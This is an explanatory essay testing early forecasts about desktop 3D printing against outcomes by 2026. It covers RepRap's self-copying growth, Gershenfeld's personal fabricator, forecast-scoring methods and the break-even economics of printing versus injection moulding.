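# The consumer 3D printing boom as a test of forecasts of radical abundance

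## Desktop 3D printing and what was predicted of it

3D printing, or additive manufacturing, makes an object from a digital file by adding material layer by layer. Most factory methods instead shape molten plastic or metal in a mould or cut the object from a larger block. Manufacturers have used 3D printers since the 1980s, at first mainly for prototypes. In the mid-2000s, university engineers began to build versions small and cheap enough for a desk. Over the following decade, some engineers, journalists, consultants and investors predicted that these desktop printers would move manufacturing into the home, and some of them expected material goods to become almost free. By 2026 people were buying millions of the printers a year, but factories still made nearly everything people owned.

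### How a desktop printer works

Printing starts with a digital model. The user draws one in design software, scans a real object, or downloads a model that someone else made. A program called a slicer then cuts the model into flat layers and works out the path the print head should follow to outline and fill each one. The filling is usually a sparse lattice, to save plastic and time.

Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) point out in *RepRap* that a printer's software only has to compute flat slices and fill them in with parallel lines, whereas cutting a complicated shape out of a block takes sophisticated planning of the tool's movements. (RepRap is an open-source project, begun at the University of Bath in England, to build a 3D printer that can print many of its own parts.) Printing also takes very little force, so the machine doesn't need the massive cast base of a machining centre.

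The printer is something like a computer-controlled glue gun. Rollers pull a plastic filament off a spool and push it into a heated chamber, where it melts. The plastic leaves through a nozzle between 0.2 and 1 millimetre wide and hardens as a thin bead on top of the layer below. When the layer is complete, the platform drops a little or the head rises, and the next layer begins. The nozzle cannot lay plastic over empty space, so steep overhangs need temporary supports. Somebody has to break these off by hand afterwards and may also need to sand the object.

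Printing is slow because the bead of plastic is thin. Bechtold (2015) wrote in *3D Printing and the Intellectual Property System* that an object often took many hours or even days. Other printers harden liquid resin with light or fuse powder with a laser, and some of those can make metal parts, but most home machines extrude plastic. They make individual parts, so a desktop printer can produce a whole comb, which is a single piece of plastic, but not a whole vacuum cleaner, which also needs a motor and wiring.

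### From the 1980s to 2026

In 1984 the American engineer Chuck Hull applied for a patent on stereolithography, which hardens resin with an ultraviolet laser. He co-founded 3D Systems two years later, and the company released the first commercial 3D printer in 1988. Around the same time, Scott and Lisa Crump developed the method of printing with melted plastic and co-founded Stratasys, the other large firm in the industry. For about the next fifteen years, the typical customer was an engineering or design company that wanted prototypes quickly.

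The move towards home 3D printing began in universities. Adrian Bowyer (2004), in *Wealth Without Money*, a page on the University of Bath's website, proposed a printer that could copy most of itself, and he started the RepRap project the next year. A group at Cornell University released a second open design, Fab@Home, in 2006. Neither was a consumer product, and finished machines were still expensive. Rhino's *Desktop RP for under $15,000* (2009), a post on a design-software maker's blog, described a new office printer at that price as the end of one of the last big barriers to an explosion in 3D design.

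The Crumps' basic patent on extrusion expired on 30 October 2009. MakerBot, which became the best-known maker of home printers, started up in New York the same year, and prices dropped fast. Bechtold cites a fall from over $30,000 to under $1,000 within a few years, and an average of $1,208 for a personal printer in 2013. *CONTEXT Report* (2015), an article on a market-research firm's figures, gives a price of about $100,000 for a 3D printer before 2007 and an average of $1,451 for a desktop machine in 2015. These drops partly reflect a change in what people were buying, since the expensive machines were industrial and the cheap ones were for hobbyists.

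The patent's role in the boom is less clear than the usual story suggests. Lawyers at Finnegan (2013), an intellectual-property firm, wrote that the expiry of extrusion patents had apparently set off the boom. Bechtold went further and wrote that open-source extrusion printers appeared only after the key patents had run out, but they appeared earlier. A RepRap prototype printed a part for itself in September 2006, and Matthew Power's magazine article *Mechanical Generation* (2008) reported at least 100 copies of the machine around the world more than a year before the patent lapsed. Bechtold notes that many European countries exempt private, non-commercial use from patent claims. That may be how the hobbyists were able to start. Expiry removed a legal risk for companies that wanted to sell such printers, so it explains the commercial boom better than the invention. But Bechtold grants that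 cheaper components, better design software and online collaboration may have mattered just as much to the boom.

Attention to consumer 3D printing peaked between about 2012 and 2014. The consultant Oliver Smith (2020), in *CES 2020 shows us what the end of the consumer 3D printing...*, traced its rise and fall at CES, the annual consumer-electronics show. A 3D Systems printer won one of the show's most coveted awards in 2013. A year later the company presented the musician will.i.am as its chief creative officer, and in 2015 it shut down its line of home printers. Smith concluded that consumer 3D printing was dead and that industrial use would dominate the next decade. He worked for a consultancy that advised industrial users, which may have influenced his view, but much of the evidence at the time supported his conclusion.

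Sales then recovered. Shipments of entry-level printers, those under $2,500, rose 39% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and these printers accounted for more than half of all spending on 3D printers, according to CONTEXT's *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026). China exported 3.62 million 3D printers in the first half of 2026, 90% more than a year before, according to *国产消费级3D打印，拿下全球9成份额* (2026), by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. These exports were worth 9.6 billion yuan, or about 2,650 yuan each, so nearly all of them must have been desktop machines. One maker's best-selling model on a large Chinese shopping site cost 1,899 yuan, less than most smartphones.

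### Adoption, displacement and abundance

The forecasters made claims of very different strength, often together, so whether they were right depends on the claim.

The weakest claim is about adoption, that many people will own a 3D printer. 3D Systems (2009) announced in August 2009 that it had bought the key assets of a firm with a printer priced below $5,000. Abe Reichental, the chief executive of 3D Systems, said the purchase brought the company closer to "making 3-D printing as common as 2-D printing is today".

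A displacement claim holds that the machine will take over from factory production. Bowyer's 2004 page has a good example. He imagined downloading an entire vacuum cleaner from the web and printing it, with no need for a shop or a mail-order warehouse. He did leave industry a role in supplying raw materials, and he expected people to buy standard parts at the supermarket along with the groceries. (He revised the page several times up to 2011, so some of the wording may be later than its date.)

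The strongest prediction is the abundance claim, that goods will become nearly free. In September 2008 Power reported Bowyer's view that the technology would decentralise all industrial production and that this would create "unlimited wealth" (Power's paraphrase). Other writers call this radical abundance, a state in which most material goods cost so little that scarcity no longer shapes ordinary life.

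Displacement doesn't by itself produce abundance, though Power's sentence moves from one to the other as if it did. A household could print everything it owns and be no better off after buying the plastic and parts and spending its evenings clearing jams. Goods could also become very cheap because factories improved, with no printers in anyone's home. Adoption doesn't lead to displacement either. Millions of households bought paper printers, Reichental's own comparison, and went on buying books from publishers.

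Keeping the claims apart also matters because their probabilities multiply. Suppose someone in 2010 thought it 90% likely that desktop printers would become common, 30% likely that they would then displace factories, and 30% likely that, if both happened, goods would become nearly free. The probability of all three is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 8%, so this person should expect printers to become common but strongly doubt that they will make goods nearly free. People who combine the claims into one forecast tend to be too confident in all of it because the first claim is so likely.

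Each claim also needs its own evidence: who owns printers for adoption, the share of goods that people make at home for displacement, and prices relative to incomes for abundance. Sales figures bear only on adoption, and imperfectly, because many of the new machines go to "print farms", workshops that run large numbers of desktop printers to fill orders. An industry observer who spoke to 财联社 estimated that China has several thousand farms with about 300,000 machines in total, and that the largest has 15,000. A farm of that size is a factory that uses inexpensive printers, and its purchases don't show that households are adopting them. Woodcock wrote in *Industrial shipments rebound as entry level surge continues* (2026) that the cheap end of the market was "making good on promises made over a decade ago", but the shipments he cited could at most support this for the promise of adoption.

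### What it takes to score a forecast

People who study forecasting have a few standard tools for deciding how good a prediction was.

Calibration is the match between how confident forecasters are and how often they are right. If someone makes a hundred predictions at 70% confidence and about seventy come true, they are well calibrated at that level; if only forty do, they are overconfident. Judging this takes many predictions, because even a well-calibrated forecaster expects about three in ten predictions at 70% to fail, so a single failure proves very little.

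The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. Each forecast is a probability p between 0 and 1, and each outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts, and lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

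Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A better forecaster, who can tell wet days from dry ones, scores lower.

That 30% is a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. The set of cases chosen for comparison is the reference class, and most of the disagreement comes from that choice. The promoters of desktop printing compared it to machines that had succeeded. The Cornell group modelled its project on the Altair 8800, the 1975 kit that helped to start home computing. The writer on Rhino's blog thought of the desktop laser printer, and Smith recalled several large news outlets agreeing that 3D printers would be as common as microwave ovens by the end of the 2010s. A reference class made up only of successes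 has a base rate of 100%, so it was bound to make the forecast look safe. The odds of displacement look much worse if the class also includes the home bread maker, or the sewing machine, which many families owned while they bought their clothes in shops.

These tools are hard to apply to the 3D printing forecasts because hardly any of them came with a probability, and many had no date either. Reichental did not say when 3D printing would be as common as printing on paper, and Bowyer set no deadline for the end of shops. A prediction without a deadline can never quite be proved wrong, since the forecaster can always say it needs more time.

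The microwave comparison had a deadline, though Smith reports it second-hand and does not quote the outlets. The *CONTEXT Report* figures include a firmer projection, more than a million printers a year by 2019, which can be marked right or wrong. But the projection had no probability attached, and it depended on new companies entering the market, so a miss could be excused if too few entered.

Most of the forecasts did not state a probability, so we cannot calculate a true Brier score for them or measure their calibration directly. Treating every flat assertion as a forecast of 100% would give each failure the worst possible score of 1. That seems too harsh on people who were writing a press release or a manifesto and might have said 60% if asked. A fairer method is to record what each person said would happen, and by when if they gave a date, and compare it with the world in 2026. This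 gives a count of hits and misses, along with a fair number of claims that nobody can judge yet.

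## Machines that copy themselves and make anything

Bowyer's 2004 page is easier to check than most forecasts of the period because it includes some arithmetic, although he set no deadline for the end of shops. He reasoned that if a printer can make its own parts, owners will build printers for each other, and nobody has to persuade a company to build millions of them. Around the same time, the physicist Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the Center for Bits and Atoms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was predicting a "personal fabricator," a home machine that could make almost any object, including working electronics. Bowyer was mainly forecasting how many machines there would be, while Gershenfeld was forecasting what a single machine could do. Both forecasts depended on the ability to print materials that cheap machines still print badly or not at all.

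### The comb example

The idea of a self-copying machine is older than 3D printing. In the mid-twentieth century the mathematician John von Neumann described one that would sit in a stockroom with unlimited spare parts. It would pick up parts at random, compare each with its instructions and fit the right ones together until it had built a copy of itself. Jones and colleagues mention an estimate of 32,000 parts for the chassis alone. Bowyer made the problem much easier by leaving out assembly. His machine would make a kit of parts for a person to assemble, and in return the person would get all the other things the printer could make.

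Bowyer thought that a printer of this kind would matter more than every other advance in the field put together, mainly because of how fast it could multiply. Suppose that an injection-moulding machine, which forces molten plastic into a metal mould, makes 10,000 combs an hour, or 240,000 a day. A self-copying printer makes one comb and one copy of itself a day, and each copy does the same, so there are 2ⁿ printers after n days. After 18 days there are 262,144, enough for the first time to make more combs a day than the moulding machine, though the moulding machine stays ahead in total output until the twenty-third day. Bowyer added that after a month there would be a printer for everyone on Earth. He was slightly out, since thirty doublings give about 1.1 billion machines and the population of 2004 needed 33, which would take three more days.

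Bowyer also expected the machines to improve quickly. The design files would come with the printer, so any owner could change them, and an old printer could make the parts for a better one. People would make each change deliberately, unlike mutations in nature, which are random and mostly harmful. He thought this process would gradually shorten the list of parts the machine could not make.

Finally, he expected people to need much less from industry. However much the first printer cost, the second would need only raw materials and assembly. People could even make the plastic, polylactic acid (PLA), at home by fermenting starch from a few tens of square metres of maize.

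In his conference address *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper* (2006), Bowyer concluded that no company would want to sell a printer that can copy itself, because it would only ever sell one. If he sold a printer for €1,000, the buyer could make copies and sell them for €900. Those buyers could charge €800, and so on down to the cost of materials, for which his target was €300. The machine itself would be worth almost nothing, even though it could create enormous wealth.

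The comb example favours the printers because it compares a growing population of them with a single moulding machine. Factories build moulding machines too, and a profitable comb maker can buy more of them. Bowyer wrote that only self-copying technology can grow exponentially, but in the 2006 address he also observed that human engineering as a whole already reproduces itself with no outside input. If so, ordinary industry can grow exponentially as well. The printers would outproduce the factories only if they kept copying themselves faster than factories could expand, and that would require the supply of everything that goes into a printer to grow as fast as the number of printers.

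Bowyer was also less confident than his arithmetic suggests. He told the 2006 audience that the machine was unlikely to become widely used, since most research projects don't change the world, and that exponential growth would run into resource limits well before the month was out. But years later, in interviews with 3DSourced, a 3D printing website, and Prusa Research, a Czech printer maker that grew out of RepRap, he said he had given the project a 50% chance. Hindsight may have influenced the later figure. On either account, his forecast of profound consequences was conditional on the printer catching on.

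### How far the copying got

Bowyer's page lists what the printer would not make for itself: steel screws, brass bushes, grease, standard electronic chips, a plug-in power supply and stepper motors, which turn in small, exact steps and position the print head. He never said that it would copy itself completely, but he did expect it to print with both an insulating plastic and a conductor, so that it could make its own wiring.

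The first copy of a RepRap started work at Bath on 29 May 2008. The parent machine had printed all of the copy's plastic parts except a belt tensioner, which the copy printed in about 20 minutes. The copy worked as well as the parent. Two builders in Toronto were the first people to buy a full set of parts from another RepRap owner, and they gave a case of dark ale in exchange.

The share of its own parts that the machine made depends on how one counts them. Jones and colleagues put it at 48% without nuts, bolts and washers, and 13% with them. Replacing some factory-made bearings with printed ones raised the first figure to 57%. Erik de Bruijn's *The Viability of Open Design* gives almost 90%, but counts only the "really important mechanical parts". Atlas Obscura's *The Utopian Promise of RepRap* gives 73% for a later model, the Snappy, whose parts clip together without screws. All of these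 figures favor the project, because they count a plastic bracket and a motor equally.

The number of machines grew very fast at first. There were four RepRaps at the start of 2008, and Jones and colleagues estimated that two and a half years later there were about 4,500 machines derived from them. That is a 1,125-fold increase, or about 10.1 doublings (log₂ 1,125) in 30 months, so the population doubled about every three months.

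If the number of machines had kept doubling every three months, there would have been one for every person by the end of 2015. The world had about 7.3 billion people that year, roughly 1.6 million times the number of machines in mid-2010. Growing by that factor takes 20.6 doublings, or a little over five years.

De Bruijn, who surveyed 386 members of the RepRap community around 2010, used a longer doubling time of six months. He thought it "entirely feasible" that the project would overtake the established 3D printer industry. At his rate, there would have been one machine per person by about the end of 2020. Halving the speed of growth delays the result by only five years, so the forecast depends little on the exact rate and almost entirely on whether the growth continues. A short run of early data provides very little evidence about that.

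The early data also overstate how much copying was going on. The first four RepRaps came from expensive commercial printers, and many later builders also used commercial printers for their parts, though one father and son cut theirs from wood. The 4,500 also include "RepStraps", machines that can print parts for a RepRap but not many of their own. MakerBot and a British firm, Bits From Bytes, were making and selling these in the ordinary way. Jones and colleagues wrote that they could not tell how many of the 4,500 were RepStraps. They based their estimate partly on sales of at least 3,000 electronics kits, which a RepRap could not make.

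Starting the count at four machines also makes the growth look more dramatic. Fewer than a hundred enthusiasts could take the total from four to a hundred, and in 2008 many engineers wanted a 3D printer but had never been able to afford one. Once they had printers, the next doubling had to come from people who were less keen.

### Why the growth stopped

In any month, the number of new self-copied printers can't exceed the smallest of four quantities:

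new printers ≤ min(sets of printed parts, kits of bought parts, people able to assemble them, people who want one)

Self-copying increases only the supply of printed parts, which the project could already make in abundance. Jones and colleagues report a total volume of 1,110 millilitres for the printed parts of Mendel, the second RepRap design, and a printing speed of 19 millilitres of finished object an hour. A full set therefore took about 58 hours to print. If all 4,500 machines of 2010 had run without a break, they could have printed more than 50,000 sets a month. At a three-month doubling time, the number of machines was growing by only about 1,200 a month.

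The bought parts were a tighter limit. Materials for a Mendel cost about €350 at retail prices, and the printed parts needed only a litre or so of plastic, so most of the money must have gone on motors, electronics, rods and bearings, which the printer didn't make. Bowyer's claim that a second machine would cost only its raw materials and assembly was true in a sense, but the "raw materials" included these factory-made parts. Printing a larger share of the parts wouldn't have removed this limit, because a printer that makes 98% of its parts still depends on a factory for every copy if the other 2% includes a chip.

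People still had to assemble each machine. *Doubling time*, a page on RepRap's wiki, calculates that with one week per generation there could be a printer for every person on Earth after 33 weeks. It assumes enough willing builders, raw material, energy and "vitamins", RepRap's word for motors, computers and other bought parts. In the last week alone, about four billion people would have had to build printers. The page apparently acknowledges the difficulty, asking below its table, "So why doesn't everyone on Earth who wants one have one already?" Bowyer's own answer, in the 3DSourced interview, was skill. He said that not everyone is an engineer, and that people can't use a 3D printer without some understanding of how it works.

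However quickly the machines could multiply, growth would have stopped once the people who wanted a printer had one. Bowyer told the same interviewer that he had expected about as many 3D printers in private hands as paper printers, and compared them to washing machines, which stand idle 95% of the time. That is a sensible forecast of adoption, but it doesn't fit well with the comb example. An owner who prints a replacement part now and then has no reason to print a second printer, except as a favour to a friend.

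Factories could also serve those people more cheaply. Bowyer, however, had expected 3D printers that can copy themselves to outnumber those that need a conventional factory. He also expected copying machines with published plans to outnumber those with secret ones. He based both predictions on evolutionary game theory in a February 2011 message to the project's developers, reproduced on the RepRap wiki. He argued that any printer, open or closed, can make parts for a RepRap, but nobody will use a RepRap to make a closed printer, so a company that closed its design had made its machine "sterile".

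This is a testable forecast, and it failed. The software developer Ronacher (2023) found that one MK4 from Prusa Research, with shipping, cost as much as three A1s from the Chinese company Bambu Lab, whose hardware designs are closed. He also found the A1 faster and more capable. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *Josef Prusa Warns Open Hardware 3D Printing Is Dead* (2025) thought that building a Voron, a popular open design, probably cost a bit more than buying a commercial printer and took a lot more tinkering. By 2026 Chinese factories were exporting more printers every day than the RepRap project had counted in its first two and a half years.

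Josef Průša, the head of Prusa Research, blames Chinese state subsidies and a flood of cheap patents, according to TechRadar's *Prusa CEO declares "open hardware desktop 3D printing is dead"*. He competes with the companies he is accusing, but subsidies may well account for part of the price gap. Even without subsidies, though, a factory buying ten thousand motors pays less for each one than a hobbyist buying four.

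In his evolutionary argument, Bowyer assumed that a machine able to reproduce would do so. He often compared RepRap to a flower and its owners to the insects that pollinate it in return for nectar. But insects can visit other flowers, and Bowyer himself told Atlas Obscura that "the fitness of the machine is decided by people." People who wanted printed objects found that a sealed machine from a shop gave them more for less work.

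His prediction of rapid improvement was much more accurate. The Mendel weighed 7 kilograms, half as much as the first RepRap design, cost 30% less in materials and could print larger objects. Volunteers also replaced the original plastic, which was sticky and stringy, with better plastics. But owners wanted a printer that worked, so the improvements followed that goal, and nobody was selecting for self-copying. The share of self-made parts stayed at 48% from the first design to the second because the developers had added factory-made bearings to make the machine sturdier. A recent descendant, reviewed in *Prusa Core One*, has a laser-cut steel frame with printed parts inside it.

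Self-copying continued in one place. TCT Magazine's *Pushing Prusa* describes a farm of 500 printers that made parts for Prusa's own machines when the company was selling about 6,000 a month. Each printer therefore made 12 sets of parts a month, or one every two and a half days, which is almost exactly the rate that the 2010 figures imply. The farm had enough capacity to multiply many times over within a year, but Prusa needed only as many printers as it could assemble and sell.

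### Gershenfeld's twenty years

Gershenfeld was more interested in how much one machine could make than in how machines multiply. In June 2005, according to passages from The Economist quoted by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, he predicted that advanced molecular machines would be on desktops within 20 years. He expected fabricators to move from factory floors into every home, as computers had, and the separate machines in his workshops to merge into one that could make almost anything. The next year he told Karagianis, who was writing for MIT, that an owner would be able to make a toaster by downloading its description, feeding in the materials and pushing a button. He wouldn't tell her when, but Fortune's *A factory of one's own*, from November 2006, reports that he could see the technological path, thought "we should be there in 20 years" and considered funding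 the bigger obstacle.

The deadlines for these forecasts were June 2025 and November 2026. Nobody can buy a machine that turns raw materials into a working toaster, so he was wrong about what the machines would be able to do.

Gershenfeld was more careful about what home manufacturing would displace. He told Fortune that people need it for what makes them unique, not for what they can get at Wal-Mart. He was also among the more sceptical about 3D printers. In *How to Make Almost Anything*, Gershenfeld (2012) wrote that the people hailing 3D printing as a revolution were mostly onlookers rather than users of the machines. He estimated that a good workshop would use its 3D printer for about one job in four, since other machines were faster or made finer, larger or stronger parts. He saw a warning in the history of the microwave oven, which some news outlets cited as proof that every home would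 have a printer. People in the 1950s had expected microwaves to be the future of cooking, but they became a convenience next to the stove.

His confidence came from the history of computing. Mainframes had given way to minicomputers, then to hobbyists' kits such as the Altair, and finally to the personal computer, which put the separate units in one box. He saw his research machines as the mainframes of fabrication and his "fab labs" as its minicomputers. A fab lab is a shared workshop with a laser cutter, milling machines, a 3D printer and equipment for making circuits. His team opened the first in Boston in December 2003. There were 15 by late 2006 and more than 100 by late 2012. In a talk that the website Edge published around 2015, he counted 400.

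The labs showed that people without engineering degrees could make working devices. Fortune mentions an eight-year-old in Ghana who made a functioning circuit board. But visitors used several different machines and factory-made components. The labs also didn't get cheaper the way computers did. In 2006 Karagianis reported a cost of about $30,000 per lab, which Gershenfeld expected to fall to $10,000 and then to $1,000. In the Edge talk he put it at $100,000. The equipment may have changed in between, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but there is no sign of the expected fall.

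The forecast date for the personal fabricator also moved. It was two decades away in 2005. In 2012 Gershenfeld described the aim as a drone that could fly right out of the printer, and wrote that this was "still years away". Around 2015 he said that the ten machines of a fab lab would become one pocket-sized machine in twenty years. An estimate based on measured progress should have shrunk by about half over that decade. Gershenfeld would answer that the delay matters little because people could already make almost anything in a fab lab, just as they used the early internet long before they had smartphones. That is a fair defence of fab labs, but it doesn't support the forecast of a fabricator in every home.

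### Why one machine can't make everything

In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (2009), Ed Sells, Bowyer's research student and the main designer of the first RepRap, listed parts that the printer was unlikely to make until the far future. They included motors, conductive cable, solenoids (coils that act as electromagnets), a heating element and some of the electronics. Sells was explaining why a printer couldn't print another printer, but his list applies about as well to a toaster, which contains a heating wire, a power cable, metal springs, a switch and a casing that has to survive the heat.

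Part of the trouble is heat. RepRap extruded PLA at 190 °C and ABS, another common plastic, at 240 °C, while copper melts at 1,085 °C. Even at the lower temperatures, the designers struggled to keep the nozzle's heat away from the rest of the machine, which was partly made of the same plastic. Their first insulating tube sometimes swelled under pressure and blocked the nozzle. A stream of molten copper would destroy the plastic object beneath it, and probably the printer too. Industrial machines avoid this by fusing metal powder with lasers, but Bowyer had ruled lasers out at the start because a printer probably couldn't make one.

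The project also tried other ways to print wiring. It announced on the RepRap website that future versions would print their own circuits, which the team had already done experimentally, and that it would look at transistors next. Yet in the 3DSourced interview, long after those experiments, Bowyer was still waiting for printed conductors that "really will conduct electricity as much as metals, with ease". A poor conductor may be good enough to light a small lamp, but in a motor winding or a power cable it wastes energy as heat.

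Semiconductors are harder still. Gershenfeld explained in the Edge talk that it is very hard to print a conductor, an insulator and a semiconductor with the same process, and almost every electronic device needs all three. The Mendel was also too coarse to print a modern chip. It positioned its nozzle to within about 0.1 millimetres, and the smallest features its designers had produced were about 1.5 millimetres across. The transistors in a modern chip measure less than 100 nanometres, so the positioning error alone was more than a thousand times the size of a transistor.

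ABS plastic shrinks as it cools, and large parts curled up from the base during printing. Commercial machines prevent this by printing inside an oven. The RepRap team tried a roasting bag filled with hot air from a hair dryer, which worked very well, but the bag got tangled in the moving parts. PLA largely solved the problem because it hardly warps. Its layers also bond better, but an extruded part is still prone to split between layers when something pulls them apart, so its strength depends on which way up it was printed.

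A new RepRap could print as precisely as the machine that printed its parts only after someone had measured and adjusted it, typically with digital callipers. The machine was also too small to print its own frame in one piece. The Mendel was 500 millimetres wide but could only print objects up to 200 millimetres wide, which is one reason its frame included steel rods.

Even with every material available, the parts would need assembling. Jones and colleagues admit that machines "fumble at manipulative tasks that would not tax a small child". Other researchers had built robots that could assemble copies of themselves, one in 135 seconds, but only from a few elaborate ready-made modules. RepRap could make simple parts but not assemble them. No machine did both, but a personal fabricator would have to in order to produce a working toaster.

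Gershenfeld's proposed solution was to build with what he calls digital materials instead of squirting plastic. He compares a 3D printer with a child who has a box of Lego. The bricks snap into exact positions, so the finished tower is more accurate than the child's hands, whereas a printer's small errors add up. The bricks can be made of different materials, the tower can be larger than its builder, and the child can take it apart and reuse the bricks. Cells build proteins in a similar way. The ribosome joins about twenty kinds of amino acid, with an error rate of around one in 10,000. Gershenfeld thought that about twenty kinds of tiny brick (conducting, insulating, semiconducting, magnetic and so on) would be enough to assemble most modern technology.

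Living things show that the physics is sound. But someone still has to manufacture the bricks, and a semiconducting brick that snaps precisely into place is hard to make. Bowyer had made the same complaint in 2004 about earlier self-copying machines, which needed a supply of "very complicated and intricate building blocks". Assembly one brick at a time is also slow, so Gershenfeld wanted the assemblers to copy themselves and work in parallel, as ribosomes do. In 2012 he was still building them from the same kinds of components as ordinary prototyping machines, and he noted that the makers of those machines had to buy their chips and stepper motors. His plan for a universal machine therefore depended on a self-copying machine, and the parts that machine could not make were the ones on Bowyer's list of exemptions.

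Desktop printers in 2026 are much better than the Mendel at what it already did. They print faster, in several colours, and in tougher plastics, some with carbon fibre mixed in. In 2004 Bowyer imagined people downloading and printing a new flute, digital camera or comb. The comb is easy and the flute is feasible; HackSpace magazine's *The future of 3D printing with Dr Adrian Bowyer* shows a playable ukulele printed in two pieces. For the camera, an owner can print the body but has to buy the image sensor, chips and battery. Hobbyists who want a drone likewise print the frame, order the motors and electronics, and assemble the parts themselves.

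## Whether printing one item costs as little as making thousands

Any desktop printer can make a comb, but people will stop buying combs only if a printed one is about as cheap. *Print me a Stradivarius*, a widely read editorial in The Economist in February 2011, gave a reason to expect that. Factories had made goods cheap through economies of scale, the fall in cost per piece as a factory makes more of them. The editorial presented 3D printing as the industrial revolution in reverse, arguing that it undermines this advantage by making it "as cheap to create single items as it is to produce thousands".

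The claim that printing one item costs as little as making thousands is roughly true if it means that a printer's first copy costs no more than its thousandth. But it can also mean that a single printed copy costs as little as one of thousands made in a factory. Only this stronger claim would threaten factories, and it is false for most goods.

A longer article in the same issue, The Economist's *3D printing* (2011), was more cautious. It called printing downloaded products at home "probably a faraway dream" and did not expect printers to replace established methods entirely. It reported that one printing process could already compete with injection moulding for runs of around 1,000 items. Neil Hopkinson, the Loughborough University engineer whose team had invented the process, expected to raise that number to tens if not hundreds of thousands within five years.

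The Economist's *A third industrial revolution* (2012) describes a correspondent watching 3D Systems print a hammer, and points out that a factory would charge thousands of dollars for a single hammer made to a customer's own design. That's true, but hardly anyone wants a custom hammer. People who need a hammer buy one of the thousands a factory has already made, so the price of a one-off doesn't affect them.

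Chris Anderson, then the editor of Wired, made a narrower case in *Makers* (2012). He argued that variety, complexity and flexibility cost nothing extra in digital fabrication, because the machine needs no new tools for a new shape. He focused mainly on small businesses whose products sell in the thousands. He accepted that printing more copies does not lower the cost of each one, and he expected mass production to survive but lose its monopoly.

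Jeremy Rifkin went much further in *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014). Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit after the producer has paid for the equipment and design. Rifkin thought that cheap printers, recycled feedstock and renewable electricity would bring it to "near zero" for many physical goods, as the internet had done for music and news. His claim excluded fixed costs, and he expected markets to survive for goods that stayed expensive to reproduce. He expected the change to take until about the middle of the century, so it is too early to judge the whole forecast.

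### The break-even quantity

A simple model shows what these writers were disagreeing about. A moulding firm first pays for a tool, the metal mould, at cost T. Each piece then costs m in plastic, machine time and labour. Over a run of n identical pieces, the cost per piece is

T/n + m

A printer needs no mould, so in the simplest version each piece costs p, however many the owner makes. The two methods cost the same when T/n + m = p. Solving for n gives the break-even quantity:

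n* = T/(p − m)

Printing is cheaper than moulding only for runs smaller than the break-even quantity, n*. For example, if a mould costs $10,000, each moulded piece costs another 50 cents and each printed piece costs $3, then n* is 10,000/(3 − 0.5), or 4,000 pieces.

| Pieces made | Cost per moulded piece | Cost per printed piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000.50 | $3.00 |
| 100 | $100.50 | $3.00 |
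| 1,000 | $10.50 | $3.00 |
| 4,000 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 100,000 | $0.60 | $3.00 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.51 | $3.00 |

The right-hand column shows what The Economist's editorial got right. An inventor testing a product can print 100 for $300. If nobody buys them, the loss is $300 instead of $10,050. If they sell, the inventor can order a mould. The magazine's longer article described this same move from a few printed samples to conventional mass production. Printing then gives factories more work instead of replacing them.

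Printing costs $3 per piece however many are made, which is a lot for anything that sells in large numbers. Moulding also does better on Rifkin's own measure, marginal cost, because one more piece costs 50 cents to mould and $3 to print. Compared with moulding, printing lowers the fixed cost but raises the marginal cost. The design file costs almost nothing to copy, but Rifkin's comparison with music works only for products that consist entirely of the file.

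By the same formula, a $10,000 mould and a break-even quantity of 1,000 mean that a printed piece costs $10 more than a moulded one. To reach the 100,000 that Hopkinson promised within five years, the difference would have to fall to 10 cents, a 99% cut. The Economist also reported his figure of ten pence, or 16 cents, for a printed snowboard buckle, which is hard to reconcile with a break-even quantity of 1,000. Even if moulded buckles cost nothing beyond the $10,000 mould, printing them at 16 cents each would be cheaper for runs of fewer than 62,500. The ten pence was probably a projection, or it left out some of the costs.

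### What goes into the price of a print

Engineering research had supported the flat line. In a cost model that Hopkinson and Phill Dickens published in 2003, a part cost the same at any quantity. *On the Economics of Additive Manufacturing* explains that they reached this result by assuming the machine was always full. The paper reports a test of that assumption at the University of Nottingham, on a machine that fuses plastic powder with a laser. An expert and a novice each ran the same series of 14 builds, with one to five copies of a test part in each build.

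When the novice printed one part alone, it cost $332.74. Printing five side by side lowered the cost to $69.86 each. The researchers calculated that filling the machine with eleven such layers, 55 parts in all, would lower it to $33.42 each, about a tenth of the cost of a single part. Printing has economies of scale only until the machine is full, because a 56th part needs a new build with its own warm-up. With a mould, the cost per piece keeps falling for as long as the mould lasts.

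Much of the cost is for machine time. The novice's single part occupied the machine for about 16 hours, including ten to cool down. At the study's rate of $12.57 an hour for the machine and overheads, that comes to about $203. Most of the remaining cost is powder, which was $56 a kilogram, many times the price of ordinary moulding plastic. Even in a well-packed build, parts fill only about a tenth of the space. Operators can reuse much of the remaining powder, but heat degrades it, so they replace between 10% and 50% of it each time.

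A cheaper machine lowers the cost of a single part less than one might expect. NIST, the US standards institute, found that the average price of a 3D printing system fell 51% between 2001 and 2011, after adjusting for inflation. The Nottingham machine cost $175,625, or $4.39 an hour over its expected life. If the laboratory had received it for free, the novice's single part would still have cost about $260.

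Failed builds add a great deal to the cost of each part. Four builds collapsed completely during the tests, two for each operator, so experience didn't seem to help. The researchers estimated one such failure for every 6,244 layers. At ten layers to the millimetre, a build that fills the machine's full height of 330 millimetres has about a 41% chance of failing, and a failure usually ruins every part in it. Including the expected cost of failures raised the novice's cost per part in a full machine by 68%, from $33.42 to $56.20. Each part was then cheaper in a build of 25 than in a full build of 55. Four failures on one machine are too few to give a precise rate, but anyone who prints thousands of layers in a row faces a similar risk.

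Labour costs less than machine time here, but it doesn't fall to zero. The novice's first full layer of five parts took almost three hours of work. Later layers averaged about 74 minutes, with no further improvement. The expert's main advantage was using about half as much new powder.

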